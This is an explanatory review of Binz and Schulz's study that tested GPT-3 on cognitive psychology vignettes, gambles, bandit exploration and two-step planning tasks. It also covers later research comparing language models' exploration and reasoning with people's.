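# Binz and Schulz's "Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3": the experiments, what they showed and what followed

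## The study's method and the twelve written scenarios

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz of the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen ran a language model, a program that continues text, through the experiments that psychologists run on people. The model was GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which was among the largest of its time. Binz and Schulz had it judge probabilities, choose between gambles, play slot machines and reason about causes, then analysed its answers much as they would have analysed a human volunteer's. Their preprint appeared in June 2022. They submitted the paper that October to *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), which published it on February 2, 2023. ChatGPT came out between submission and publication, so GPT-3 was already an old model by the time most readers saw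 the study.

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word, using hundreds of billions of words from the internet and books. When a user types some text, called a prompt, the model produces text that is likely to follow. If the prompt contains an instruction, with or without a few worked examples, the model can often carry it out without further training. Researchers call this in-context learning. The whole study depends on it, because it lets a psychologist type in roughly what a human participant would read and record the reply.

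### Why experiments and not benchmarks

Developers mostly evaluate language models on benchmarks, large fixed sets of questions scored by the share of correct answers. Binz and Schulz see two weaknesses in this. First, by 2022 the newest models already scored above the human level on most of the standard benchmarks, so the results were no longer very informative. Second, and more important to them, a score shows whether a model got the right answer but not how, and there are usually several ways to get it.

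Psychologists have faced that difficulty for a century, since they can't observe a participant's method directly either. Their better experiments use questions on which different methods give different answers. When estimating the chance that a patient has a disease, someone who ignores how common the disease is will give a different probability from someone who takes it into account. Psychologists can therefore learn as much about a participant's method from a wrong answer as from a right one.

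Binz and Schulz use the horse Clever Hans as an illustration. In 1904, sixteen leading academics of the Prussian Academy of Sciences signed a statement that Hans could solve mathematical problems at a human-like level. He would have done very well on a benchmark of sums, but the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then spent years testing him systematically and showed that he was reacting to the people who watched him.

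This case for psychology experiments assumes that they can separate the methods a program uses, though psychologists designed them to separate the methods people use. A program may reach the human answer by a route that no experimenter thought to block, because no human participant would take it. One such route is memorization of the paper that published the experiment, which is the main problem with the first half of the study.

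### The set-up

Binz and Schulz accessed GPT-3 through OpenAI's public API, which lets outside programs send prompts to the company's models. The API offered GPT-3 in four sizes, named Ada, Babbage, Curie and Davinci, and they used Davinci, the most powerful, unless they said otherwise. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next word, to 0 and treated the answers at that setting as deterministic. They left all other settings at their defaults.

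Giving GPT-3 the same prompt again should produce the same answer, which keeps the record clean, but each vignette contributes only one observation. A psychologist who reports that people fail a problem has put it to dozens or hundreds of them. Binz and Schulz leave open whether to regard GPT-3 as one participant or many, since it is one model that learned from text by many writers. For the written scenarios, at least, it is hard to see it as more than one participant.

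The article gives the model's name only as Davinci, which OpenAI used for several models. Loya, Sinha and Futrell (2023), who reran one of the study's later experiments in *Exploring the Sensitivity of LLMs' Decision-Making Capabilities*, identify it as text-davinci-002. That fits the study's date, because *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), a status report on informal tests from June 2022, used text-davinci-002 as the current version of GPT-3.

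OpenAI had given text-davinci-002 extra training in following instructions, and Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists it as GPT-3.5, not GPT-3. If Loya and colleagues have the version right, the PNAS description of a model "only taught to predict future word occurrences" isn't quite accurate, and some of the good behaviour may be due more to the extra training than to the model's size.

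The data and code are public, but nobody can settle this with an exact rerun of the prompts. OpenAI announced in 2023, in *GPT-4 API general availability*, that both the plain davinci model and text-davinci-002 would stop being available on January 4, 2024. The scores below are therefore a record of one model in 2022.

### The twelve vignettes

The researchers gave GPT-3 twelve well-known vignettes, which are short written scenarios followed by a question. They sorted each reply as correct, wrong in a way that people commonly are, or neither, and counted the first two kinds as human-like. Where a problem offered only the correct answer and the common wrong one, they added a third option so that the model could also give an answer that was not human-like.

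| Vignette | What it asks | GPT-3's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linda | Is an outspoken former activist more probably a bank teller, or a bank teller and a feminist? | Teller and feminist | Teller |
| Cab | A witness says the cab was blue. How probable is it that the cab was blue? | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| Hospital | Does a large or a small hospital have more days with over 60% boys? | About the same | The small one |
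| Toma | Which question would best reveal why a boy is late again? (two versions) | The better question both times | The same |
| Medical test | Which of two tests should a doctor run to tell two diseases apart? | The tetherscopic examination | The intraocular smear |
| Wason cards | Which of the cards A, K, 4 and 7 must one turn to test a rule? | A and 7 | A and 7 |
| Bat and ball | They cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |
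| Widgets | 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. How long do 100 machines need for 100? | 100 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Lily pads | A patch doubles daily and covers a lake in 48 days. When did it cover half? | 24 days | 47 days |
| Blickets | Which of two objects turns on a machine? | Object A only | Object A only |
| Allergy | Which flowers must go from a bouquet to stop the sneezing? | The blue ones | The blue ones |
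| Pills | Would a man still have died without one of his two pills? (four cases) | All four correct | Yes, no, yes, no |

That makes six right and six wrong, and each of the six errors is one that people make too.

The cab problem shows best how such a question separates methods. In the city 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness to a night-time accident says that the cab was blue, and the court has established that this witness names the right colour 80% of the time. People commonly neglect the 85 and the 15, and someone who does so entirely will answer 80%. The correct calculation weighs both facts:

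P(blue, given that the witness says blue) = (0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

Out of 100 cabs, the witness would correctly call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue and mistakenly call 17 of the 85 green ones blue, so only 12 of those 29 reports, or about 0.41, would be true. GPT-3 answered 0.4 without showing any working. Binz and Schulz count this as approximately correct, which seems fair, since no common mistake produces that answer.

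The Linda problem comes from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Linda is 31 and outspoken, and as a philosophy student she had strong views on social justice. People tend to judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 made the same error. It did not choose the option the researchers had added, that Linda belongs to the NRA, the American gun lobby.

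In the hospital problem, about 45 babies are born each day at one hospital and about 15 at another, and the question is which hospital has more days in a year when over 60% of the babies are boys. The smaller one does, because small samples tend to stray further from the average. If boys and girls are equally likely, the smaller hospital has such a day about 15% of the time, or about 55 days a year, compared with about 7%, or 25 days, at the larger one. GPT-3 answered that the two numbers of days would be within 5% of each other, which is also the answer people usually give.

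In the medical test scenario, a patient has Chamber-of-Commerce disease with probability 0.8 and Elk's disease with probability 0.2. The tetherscopic examination is positive in 90% of patients with Chamber-of-Commerce disease and 20% of those with Elk's disease. The intraocular smear is positive in 90% of patients with Elk's disease and 10% of those with Chamber-of-Commerce disease. A doctor who names the likelier disease after seeing the result will be right 88% of the time with the examination and 90% with the smear. The smear is slightly more accurate, but people tend to choose the examination because it tests for the disease they already suspect. GPT-3 also chose the examination, in line with what psychologists call congruence bias.

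One scenario, taken from a study of preschoolers' questions, concerns Toma, a boy who is often late. In one version, he could not find something on three of six late days and his bicycle broke on two, so the best question is whether he lost something. In the other, the bicycle accounts for five of eight late days, so the best question is about the bicycle. GPT-3 changed its answer accordingly. Counting the reasons is enough to get both versions right, and perhaps nobody needs to do more than that.

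Peter Wason's card problem is much harder for people. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one face has an even number on the other. The right choices are the A and the 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 can't break it whatever is on its back. Most people choose the A and the 4, and typically only 10 to 20% get it right. GPT-3 chose the right pair.

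The bat, widget and lily pad problems make up the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the economist Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each problem has a wrong answer that comes to mind first, and finding the right one takes a moment's checking. GPT-3 gave the quick wrong answer to all three. The prompts asked for an immediate answer and did not invite the model to write out any steps, so it had little opportunity to check its answers.

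GPT-3 did better on the three causal vignettes. In the first, which involved imaginary objects called blickets that turn on a machine, it correctly picked out the one that turned on the machine by itself. It also identified the flowers that caused an allergy. In the third vignette, two of four pills are deadly, and GPT-3 answered four questions of the form "if he had not taken pill B, could he still have died?"

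All twelve of GPT-3's replies counted as human-like, but the standard is rather loose. On a three-option question such as Linda's, two options count as human-like, so a program that chose at random would pass two times in three. The Toma prompts kept just two options. The count means more for the open questions, where GPT-3 could have given a reply that failed the standard, such as 0.6 or 31 days, but did not.

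### Four small changes

The researchers then slightly altered four of the vignettes to see whether the model would follow the new text or repeat the answer to the old one. They call these versions adversarial.

Binz and Schulz left the cab story unchanged but asked for the probability that the cab was black. Every cab in the story is green or blue, so the correct answer is zero. GPT-3's answer was 0.2, which appears in the story as the witness's error rate.

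They laid out Wason's cards in a different order, 4, 7, A, K. Nothing in the logic depends on the order, but the reply changed from A and 7 to A and K. (Both replies happen to fit the rule "A and whichever card comes last". Two data points can't show that this is what went on, but they show how far a correct answer can be from a correct method.)

They wrote that the bat cost $1.00 more than *the bat*, which is impossible, and GPT-3 still priced the ball at $0.10.

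The fourth change turned the pill problem into one about a box that makes a sound when certain objects sit on it. Red and green objects set it off, but blue and yellow ones don't. When asked about a box with a green and a yellow object on it, GPT-3 said the box would not have sounded without the yellow one. When asked whether the box would sound with only the green object, it said yes. Faced with the contradiction, it changed its second answer to no.

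These are bad failures, but Binz and Schulz give too little support for their claim that the mistakes are unlike human ones, because they report no human answers to the altered versions. Plenty of people would overlook "more than the bat", or assume it was a misprint, and say ten cents. The box dialogue is also hard to interpret because it changes the objects, the effect and the form of the questions at once, and its final question asks the model to explain something false. The black cab and the reordered cards make clearer comparisons.

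The four failures also can't be used to estimate how often GPT-3 fails. Binz and Schulz's preprint (2022) describes these prompts as "deliberately designed to confuse GPT-3", and neither version of the paper reports how many other changes the researchers tried without effect. The failures do show that GPT-3 could answer the famous wording correctly and still get a near copy wrong.

### What the answers can and cannot tell

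The other difficulty is training-data contamination, which occurs when a test or its answer appears in the text a model was trained on. All twelve scenarios come from published psychology, several from the field's most discussed experiments. GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the internet, so its training data very probably included the Linda problem.

Contamination of the training data casts doubt on GPT-3's errors as well as its correct answers. Texts about the Linda problem and the bat-and-ball problem give the right answer and, usually at greater length, the wrong one that most people give. A model that merely reproduced what tends to follow these problems in print would therefore produce a mixture of right answers and classic human mistakes, which the study's scoring counts as human-like. When the study came out, Binz himself said that GPT-3 may already have known the Linda problem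 and people's usual answer to it (Schlichtmeier, 2023, *A psychological look at GPT-3*).

Because the vignettes were not new and GPT-3's answers did not hold up under rewording, one can't tell whether "A and 7" came from logic, memory, or a mix of the two that fails when the cards are reordered. Fragile answers to new vignettes would have pointed to weak reasoning, but still to reasoning of some sort. If the answers had held up, it would matter less that the model had been trained on the originals. Binz and Schulz asked in the preprint whether GPT-3 could pass as a human participant based on the vignettes, and answered no.

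The card prompt printed in the preprint's appendix contains an error. It says that each card has a number on one side and "a colored patch" on the other, then shows cards marked A, K, 4 and 7. The phrase seems to come from another common version of the puzzle, which uses numbers and colours. Taken literally, the question makes no sense, because if the back of the 7 is a patch of colour, it can't hide a vowel and there is no reason to turn it. GPT-3 still gave the textbook answer. Shiffrin and Mitchell (2023), in *Probing the psychology of AI models*, a PNAS commentary on the study, quote the prompt with "a letter" where the preprint has the patch, so it is uncertain which wording the model received. If it received the preprint's wording, the reply looks more like recognition of a famous puzzle than an attempt to solve the one it was given. This is weak evidence, though, because a charitable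 human reader would also correct the sentence without noticing.

To avoid the problems with famous texts, Binz and Schulz switched to task-based experiments, in which a program generates new wording for every trial. Other researchers kept using vignettes and reflection problems but tried to find better ways to ask them.

### Later models on the same kind of problem

Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski (2023) tested a series of OpenAI models on problems they designed to resemble the Cognitive Reflection Test and on semantic illusions, which are questions with a false detail that people tend to miss (how many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?). As the models grew, they gave more of the quick, wrong, human-looking answers, but ChatGPT's answers were mostly correct. GPT-3's three failures on the reflection test therefore look like a stage in the models' development,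 when they were large enough to produce the tempting answer but did not yet reach the correct one.

According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Kosinski explains the older models' performance by saying that they "do not have internal reasoning loops" and can only intuit the next word. ChatGPT could write out intermediate steps and use them, as a person uses a notepad. This can't fully explain the improvement, because the ChatGPT models stayed accurate even when the researchers prevented them from writing out steps. Their immediate answers had also improved, possibly because the models had more practice on problems of this type during training.

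Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi (2024) gave seven language models tasks from the same psychological literature, and their results fit poorly with GPT-3's twelve out of twelve. The models were often wrong, but often in ways that do not match the human biases. They also gave different answers to the same task on different occasions, which a single reply at temperature 0 can't reveal. GPT-3's consistent record of human-like errors may therefore owe something to the choice of twelve very famous problems and the use of only one answer to each.

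*Recitation over Reasoning* (2025), by Kai Yan and colleagues, is the closest successor to the four altered vignettes. It pairs elementary-school problems with near copies that subtly change a condition. The models tested included thinking models, which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Changing one phrase could lower the performance of OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, two of the strongest such models at that time, by 60%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these results are weak evidence of how a model of late 2026 would do. The pairing remains useful because researchers can test for the kind of memorization suspected in GPT-3's answer "A and 7" by measuring the gap between a model's score on the familiar problem and its score on the near copy.

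## Choosing between gambles and exploring unknown options

Binz and Schulz began their task-based experiments with more than 13,000 choices between two gambles, like a 37% chance of 81 dollars or a guaranteed 26 dollars. The gambles came from a dataset that other researchers had published in 2021, which let Binz and Schulz compare the model's choices with people's.

### The gambles

Binz and Schulz scored each choice by its regret, the expected payoff of the best option minus that of the chosen one, so lower scores are better. An 80% chance of 4,000 dollars is worth 3,200 on average, so someone who prefers a guaranteed 3,000 has a regret of 200, and someone who takes the gamble has none. Under this measure, caution counts as a mistake, though many reasonable people would take the 3,000.

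Of the four GPT-3 models, only Davinci had lower regret than random choice, but its regret was higher than people's (P < .001 for both comparisons).

To find out how much GPT-3's performance depended on wording, Binz and Schulz wrote twelve versions of the prompt and ran each on 2,500 of the gambles. The versions either asked a question or made a request ("Please select one of the following options"), offered dollars, euros or coins, and labelled the options F and J or 1 and 2. GPT-3 beat chance with ten of the versions but stayed below the human level. It did not beat chance with the other two, which were requests with the labels F and J, one in dollars and one in euros. Its performance was fairly robust to wording, but a researcher who had started with one of those two prompts would have concluded that GPT-3 couldn't do the task.

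### Measuring a bias with matched problems

To test whether GPT-3 errs in the same way as people, which regret can't show, Binz and Schulz used pairs of problems from Kahneman and Tversky's work on prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk.

The framing pair presents the same choice as a gain and as a loss. In one problem, the player receives 1,000 dollars and then chooses between a 50% chance of another 1,000 and a certain gain of 500. In the other, the player receives 2,000 dollars and then chooses between a 50% chance of losing 1,000 and a certain loss of 500. In both problems, the gamble leaves the player with either 1,000 or 2,000 dollars, and the safe option leaves 1,500.

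For this test the researchers set the temperature to 1 and obtained the probability that GPT-3 would take the gamble. In the preprint's appendix, Binz and Schulz give 0.515 for the version with gains and 0.617 for the version with losses. They converted each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and subtracted:

ln(0.6165 / 0.3835) − ln(0.5151 / 0.4849) ≈ 0.47 − 0.06 = 0.41

Zero would mean that the wording made no difference, and a positive number means that it shifted choices the way it does in people. The odds of gambling were about 1.5 times as high when the problem was worded in terms of losses.

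By this method they found three of the six biases they looked for:

- the framing effect;
- the certainty effect, a preference for guaranteed outcomes even when they are worth slightly less on average;
- the overweighting bias, which makes the step from 1% to 2% count for more than the step from 41% to 42%.

Binz and Schulz did not find the reflection effect, the isolation effect or magnitude perception in GPT-3. The isolation effect is a change in preference when the same gamble is presented in stages. Magnitude perception makes the difference between 10 and 20 dollars seem larger than the difference between 110 and 120 dollars.

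The PNAS article defines the reflection effect backwards, as seeking risk with gains and avoiding it with losses. Kahneman and Tversky found that people mostly avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. The slip seems confined to the definition, because the appendix scores the classic pair in the usual direction.

A tally of three out of six hides a good deal, as five of the appendix's problems show.

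| Riskier option | Safer option | GPT-3's probability of taking the riskier one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4,000 | Certain 3,000 | 0.28 |
| 20% chance of winning 4,000 | 25% chance of winning 3,000 | 0.22 |
| The same 20% chance, in two stages | The same 25% chance, in two stages | 0.67 |
| 80% chance of losing 4,000 | Certain loss of 3,000 | 0.69 |
| 20% chance of losing 4,000 | 25% chance of losing 3,000 | 0.38 |

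On the classic reflection pair, GPT-3 avoided the gamble with gains (0.28) and took it with losses (0.69), as people do. With the 20% and 25% chances, it again shifted toward the riskier option when gains became losses, while people shift away from it. Binz and Schulz count the certainty effect as found, but it reverses in one pair. People become more likely to try for the 4,000 when the 3,000 is no longer certain, whereas GPT-3 became slightly less likely to. Binz and Schulz do not explain in the main text how they combined several pairs into one verdict.

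The isolation effect result is even odder. GPT-3 was three times as likely to take the gamble when it was presented in stages, yet this counts as not having the bias because people's preferences shift in the opposite direction.

Contamination is a worry here too, because Kahneman and Tversky's problems are about as famous as the Linda problem, and the versions in the appendix keep the original amounts and odds. Memorization is unlikely to explain the results on the 13,000 gambles, but it could well have contributed to the three biases.

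### The horizon task

The prompt gives the odds in the gambles, but in a two-armed bandit the player has to learn the average payoffs of two slot machines by choosing between them repeatedly. Playing the machine that has paid better so far earns money now. Playing the other may reveal that it is better, which is useful only if there are choices left. People explore both by picking an option because they know less about it (directed exploration) and through noise in their choices that leads them to try options that look worse (random exploration).

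Robert Wilson and colleagues published the horizon task in 2014 to distinguish the two. It consists of many short games, each with a new pair of machines. In the standard version, as *Random Exploration is Random* (2026) describes it, one machine gives an average of 40 or 60 points, and the other's average differs by 4, 8, 12, 20 or 30. Individual rewards vary around the average with a standard deviation of 8 points, according to *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*. The experimenter sets the first four choices. The player then has either one or six free choices, and knows how many.

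The dictated choices control how much the player knows about each machine. In the equal condition, the player sees two payouts from each machine, so neither is better known, and choosing the one with the lower average counts as random exploration. In the unequal condition, the player sees one payout from one machine and three from the other, and choosing the machine seen once counts as directed exploration.

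Suppose slot machine F has paid 48 once and slot machine J has paid 50, 57 and 46. J is the better bet if only one choice is left, but with six left it may be worth trying F. A single payout is weak evidence of F's average, and if F turns out to pay more than J, it can be chosen five more times.

This analysis uses only the first free choice in each game, because players have seen different outcomes by the time they make later ones. Games with a single free choice serve as a baseline. Some people like or dislike unfamiliar options regardless of what they could learn from them, and some are just careless. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that comparing the two horizons controls for such habits, because players can't use what they learn from a game's last choice later in that game.

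Binz and Schulz fitted a logistic regression to the first free choices in each condition. For the equal condition it is

P(choose J) = σ(w₁·D + w₂·h + w₃·D·h + b)

where D is J's average payout so far minus F's, h is 0 in games with one free choice and 1 in games with six, b is a constant preference for J, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The regression for the unequal condition has the same form, but it predicts the choice of the less familiar machine, and D is that machine's average minus the other's. A player who uses directed exploration will have a positive w₂ in the unequal condition, because a longer horizon makes the less familiar machine more attractive. A player who adds noise when it is useful will have a negative w₃ in the equal condition, because a longer horizon weakens the pull of the payout difference. Humans show both effects.

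### How GPT-3 beat people without exploring

GPT-3 played 3,200 games, the same number ten human participants would play. Its average regret was 2.72, against 3.24 for people. The test comparing them (P < .001) has 38,878 degrees of freedom, so it treats every choice as independent, although many came from the same person. It therefore probably overstates the certainty of the difference.

In games with one free choice, GPT-3 and people did equally well (P = .97). In the longer games, GPT-3 began with less regret than people, but people improved more from choice to choice and ended slightly ahead, though not significantly (P = .23). This is what one would expect if people use early choices to learn and GPT-3 doesn't.

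In the regressions, GPT-3 favoured the machine with the higher average (w₁ = 0.18 ± 0.01), but the horizon did not significantly change this preference (w₃ = −0.02 ± 0.02, P = .14). A longer horizon also did not significantly increase how often it chose the less familiar machine (w₂ = −0.15 ± 0.27, P = .58). Binz and Schulz conclude that GPT-3 did not use directed exploration, and they attribute this to training on text alone. However, the w₂ estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about −0.68 to 0.38, so a modest effect in the human direction is possible.

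A player can do well on this test of exploration without exploring, because the four dictated choices already provide most of the information needed. One simple strategy is pure exploitation, which means picking the machine with the higher average so far. With the standard payoffs, all five gaps equally common and two payouts seen from each machine, this strategy finds the better machine on the first free choice about 89% of the time. Its average regret is about 0.7, compared with 7.4 for random choice. Binz and Schulz don't list their payoffs in the article, but if they used the standard ones, both GPT-3 and the human participants did much worse than this strategy would. To outperform people, GPT-3 needed only to use the payouts in its prompt somewhat more consistently than they did.

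The same strategy can fail badly elsewhere. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a classic example in which two machines pay either 0 or 1 and the player starts with one payout from each. If the better machine pays 0 and the worse one pays 1, a player who always chooses the machine with the higher average will stay with the worse one forever, because its average can never fall to 0.

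### Was any of it random exploration?

Binz and Schulz took the effect of the payout difference as a sign of "at least a rudimentary form of random exploration". This is weak evidence, because a player who never explored and always chose the machine with the higher average would respond to the difference even more strongly.

The better argument is that GPT-3 responded rather weakly to the difference in payouts. With w₁ at 0.18 and a gap of ten points, the formula predicts that it will choose the better-paying machine about 86% of the time. But the temperature was 0, so sampling added no noise to its choices. Something in the prompt presumably led it to choose the worse machine, perhaps the order of the payouts or a letter it was biased towards. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* examines a similar question about noise in human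 choices.

The usual measure of random exploration is stricter. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration* defines it as the change from short to long horizons in how often players choose the machine with the lower average. GPT-3 showed no reliable change, so by this standard there is no good evidence that it used either directed or random exploration.

### Casinos, funds and familiar letters

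The horizon task had twelve prompt versions, which combined the three currencies, two kinds of label and two cover stories (the original casino and one about investing in funds). GPT-3 beat chance in all twelve and beat people in eleven. It did better with the labels 1 and 2 than with F and J, and better with dollars than with coins. It did not add noise strategically in any version.

When the funds were labelled F and J, the investment story made GPT-3 lean further towards the option it had seen more often, the opposite of directed exploration. Binz and Schulz call this risk-averse and suggest that it could be a sensible adjustment to high financial stakes. But that doesn't easily explain why they report it only for F and J, since the stakes are the same whatever the funds are called. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) has since found that the meaning of the words in such a task biases how language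 models explore.

GPT-3 had a strong tendency to choose the machine it had seen more often, even when there was no reason to. In the preprint, but not in the article's main text, Binz and Schulz suggested that this came partly from its training, since a phrase that has just occurred in a text, such as "Option F", is likely to occur again. People also repeat themselves, but in the horizon task other processes seem to override the habit. If Binz and Schulz are right, some of what looks like an attitude to risk may only reflect the tendency of words to recur.

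### Exploration in later models

In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of study into a standard test. They ran 35 language models through seven psychology experiments at temperature 0 and derived ten measures of behaviour in addition to the scores. They scaled the results so that 0 stands for random choice and 1 for the average person. To measure random exploration, they used the interaction with horizon (w₃ above), which avoids the weakness in the earlier reading.

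Of the seven well-known models discussed in detail, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, six scored higher than people on the horizon task. The exception was one of Google's models. Almost none of the seven explored as people do, except the chat version of Llama 2, which explored at random more than people did. GPT-3's combination of a high score and little exploration was therefore common among models from the next two years.

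Prompting and training can both change how models explore. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often settle early on a worse option when the prompt only implies a need to explore. In *When Greedy Wins* (2025), models improved at bandit tasks after training on expert play or by reinforcement learning, and the gains carried over to games six times longer than those in training.

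*Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared thinking models with ordinary ones and with people, using existing human data from two games. The simple game has two machines with fixed average rewards and lasts ten rounds; 45 people had played it. The harder one has four machines whose average rewards drift over 300 rounds; 31 people had played it. The researchers estimated how much a player's uncertainty about a machine adds to its appeal. A positive number indicates directed exploration. The table gives that estimate and the total regret in each game, with o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at their high thinking settings. UCB is a standard algorithm that adds a bonus for uncertainty.

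| Player | Directed exploration, two machines | Regret | Directed exploration, four drifting machines | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.08 | 11.3 | 0.88 | 1,509 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.26 | 13.5 | −7.98 | 3,599 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.11 | 11.0 | −6.06 | 3,686 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22 | 10.9 | −4.42 | 3,089 |
| o3-mini (thinking) | 2.56 | 14.1 | −4.19 | 1,804 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) | 1.10 | 15.7 | −2.93 | 1,551 |
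| DeepSeek-R1 (thinking) | 3.61 | 14.0 | −2.46 | 1,532 |
| UCB algorithm | 1.40 | 14.7 | −9.98 | 2,308 |

In the simple game, the thinking models matched or exceeded the human level of directed exploration, and their regret was higher as a result. Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 hardly explored and had the least regret, much like GPT-3 in the horizon task. With only ten rounds, a player has little time to recover the reward given up by exploring.

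With drifting payoffs, the thinking models had far less regret than the others, and two of them nearly matched people. Their estimates for directed exploration were still negative, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a failure to explore effectively. That interpretation needs some caution, because UCB, in the last row of the table, has the most negative estimate of all even though it is designed to seek out uncertainty. UCB's formula assumes that payoffs stay fixed, so the measure may mainly reflect whether a player returns to machines it has neglected for a while, which people do and the thinking models mostly didn't.

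Zhang and colleagues also varied the temperature of the models that do not reason before answering, and found no systematic change in how those models explored. Random word choice and random exploration seem to be separate in practice too.

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) tested exploration with far more options than a bandit task offers. It used the video game Little Alchemy 2, in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to discover new ones, up to 720 in total. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. In 500 trials, people found 42 elements on average, GPT-4o found 35, and two Llama models found 25 and 9. The reasoning model o1 found 177.

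Pan and colleagues distinguish two reasons for trying an element: the player has seldom used it, or it is likely to open up many further combinations. "Human", for instance, leads to 83 new elements, and "alien" to one. People weighed both reasons. GPT-4o and the Llama models gave almost no weight to the further combinations, and raising the temperature only made them favour seldom-used elements more. The o1 model gave both reasons more weight than people did. But players share the game's recipes online, so part of o1's lead may come from recipes it had memorised.

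In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) ruled out that kind of help with an alchemy game whose recipes they shuffled between versions. On each of 144 trials, players chose one of six potions and tried to work out its recipe. The 175 human participants gradually explored the potions, each in their own way. Most of the models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, either kept brewing one potion they had solved or did surprisingly badly, and having them reason step by step helped only a little. Newer models have since replaced these. An important difference from the horizon task for testing them is that the game ends with a surprise exam on all six potions, so a player who never explored would do poorly.

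## Planning ahead and telling causes from correlations

Psychologists use the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues published in 2011, to find out whether people plan. The player's first choice only affects where they make the second one, whereas every choice in the horizon task earns a reward immediately.

In the version that Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3, the player travels in search of treasure. Each round, the player chooses a spaceship to planet X or planet Y. The ship reaches the chosen planet with probability 0.7 and otherwise lands on the other one. The player then trades with one of two local aliens and receives either treasure or junk. Each alien's chance of giving treasure starts between 0.25 and 0.75 and drifts slowly, so there is always something to learn, but the ships' reliability never changes.

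A player can learn this game in two ways. Model-free learning means repeating actions that were followed by reward, without representing why they paid. Model-based learning means learning how actions lead to states and rewards, and choosing by reasoning over that knowledge. (The "model" in these terms is the player's knowledge of the game and has nothing to do with language models.)

The two ways lead to different choices only after a ship has gone astray. Suppose a player boards the ship to X, lands on Y and gets treasure there. The estimated value of Y rises from 0.5 to 0.6, while X stays at 0.5. A model-based player then compares the ships:

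Ship to X: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

Ship to Y: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57

The model-based player switches to the ship to Y, since that ship is more likely to lead back to Y, where the treasure was. A model-free player has learned only that boarding the ship to X was followed by treasure, so it boards that ship again. If Y had yielded junk, the model-based player would have stayed with the ship to X, and the model-free player would have become more likely to leave it.

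| Last round | Model-free player tends to | Model-based player tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the chosen planet, got treasure | Repeat | Repeat |
| Reached the chosen planet, got junk | Switch | Switch |
| Landed on the other planet, got treasure | Repeat | Switch |
| Landed on the other planet, got junk | Switch | Repeat |

People typically show a mixture of the two patterns.

### GPT-3's choice of spaceship

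Binz and Schulz ran the task 200 times, with 20 rounds in each run. After finding treasure, GPT-3 was less likely to choose the same ship again if that ship had gone astray (χ² = 36.53, P < .001). After getting junk, it was more likely to choose the same ship again if that ship had gone astray (χ² = 5.17, P = .023). Both results match the model-based column of the table, and Binz and Schulz conclude that GPT-3 used a deliberate, model-based approach.

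That is slightly more than the tests can show. The reported sample sizes, 1,984 and 1,816, add up to 3,800, the number of rounds that had a previous round. Each test therefore seems to compare rare landings with common ones after the same outcome. Model-free learning makes a player equally likely to repeat a choice in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison. A player who mixed the two kinds of learning, as people do, could pass both tests.

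Binz and Schulz checked whether the result depended on the story by using a different one with the same probabilities, in which a musician flies between mountains on a magic carpet and performs for genies. GPT-3 again tended to switch after a reward that followed a rare landing (χ² = 20.30, P < .001). The effect after an unrewarded rare landing went in the expected direction but was not significant (χ² = 1.08, P = .30). That effect had also been the weaker one in the original story, so the evidence for planning comes mostly from the rewarded rounds.

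In the preprint, Binz and Schulz remark that this result is at odds with GPT-3's quick, wrong answers on the reflection test, and suggest there may be no simple answer to whether GPT-3 deliberates. The spaceship task may also have required less deliberation than it seemed to.

### A simple rule that looks like planning

Coda-Forno and colleagues, who followed the same method for CogBench, give an example of the prompt. Each line of the travel record lists the planet the ship was bound for, the planet it reached, the alien and the result. The prompt ends with the question of whether to take the ship to planet X or planet Y.

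A player could answer by naming the planet where treasure last turned up, or the other planet if the last trade brought junk. This rule reproduces every entry in the model-based column. The player doesn't need to estimate how often ships go astray or compare expected values, because each ship is named for the planet it usually reaches. The wording of the prompt supplies the fact that a ship to X usually reaches X, so the player doesn't have to learn it from the journeys, though using it could still be called planning of a sort.

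Psychologists knew of this kind of problem before anyone gave the task to a language model. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated players who used shortcuts instead of working out where their actions were likely to lead. One, called "reward-as-cue", treats the place and outcome of the last trade as a signal for what to do next, much like the rule above. Another, "latent-state", uses past rewards to estimate which of the two places is currently better, then takes the action it associates with that place.

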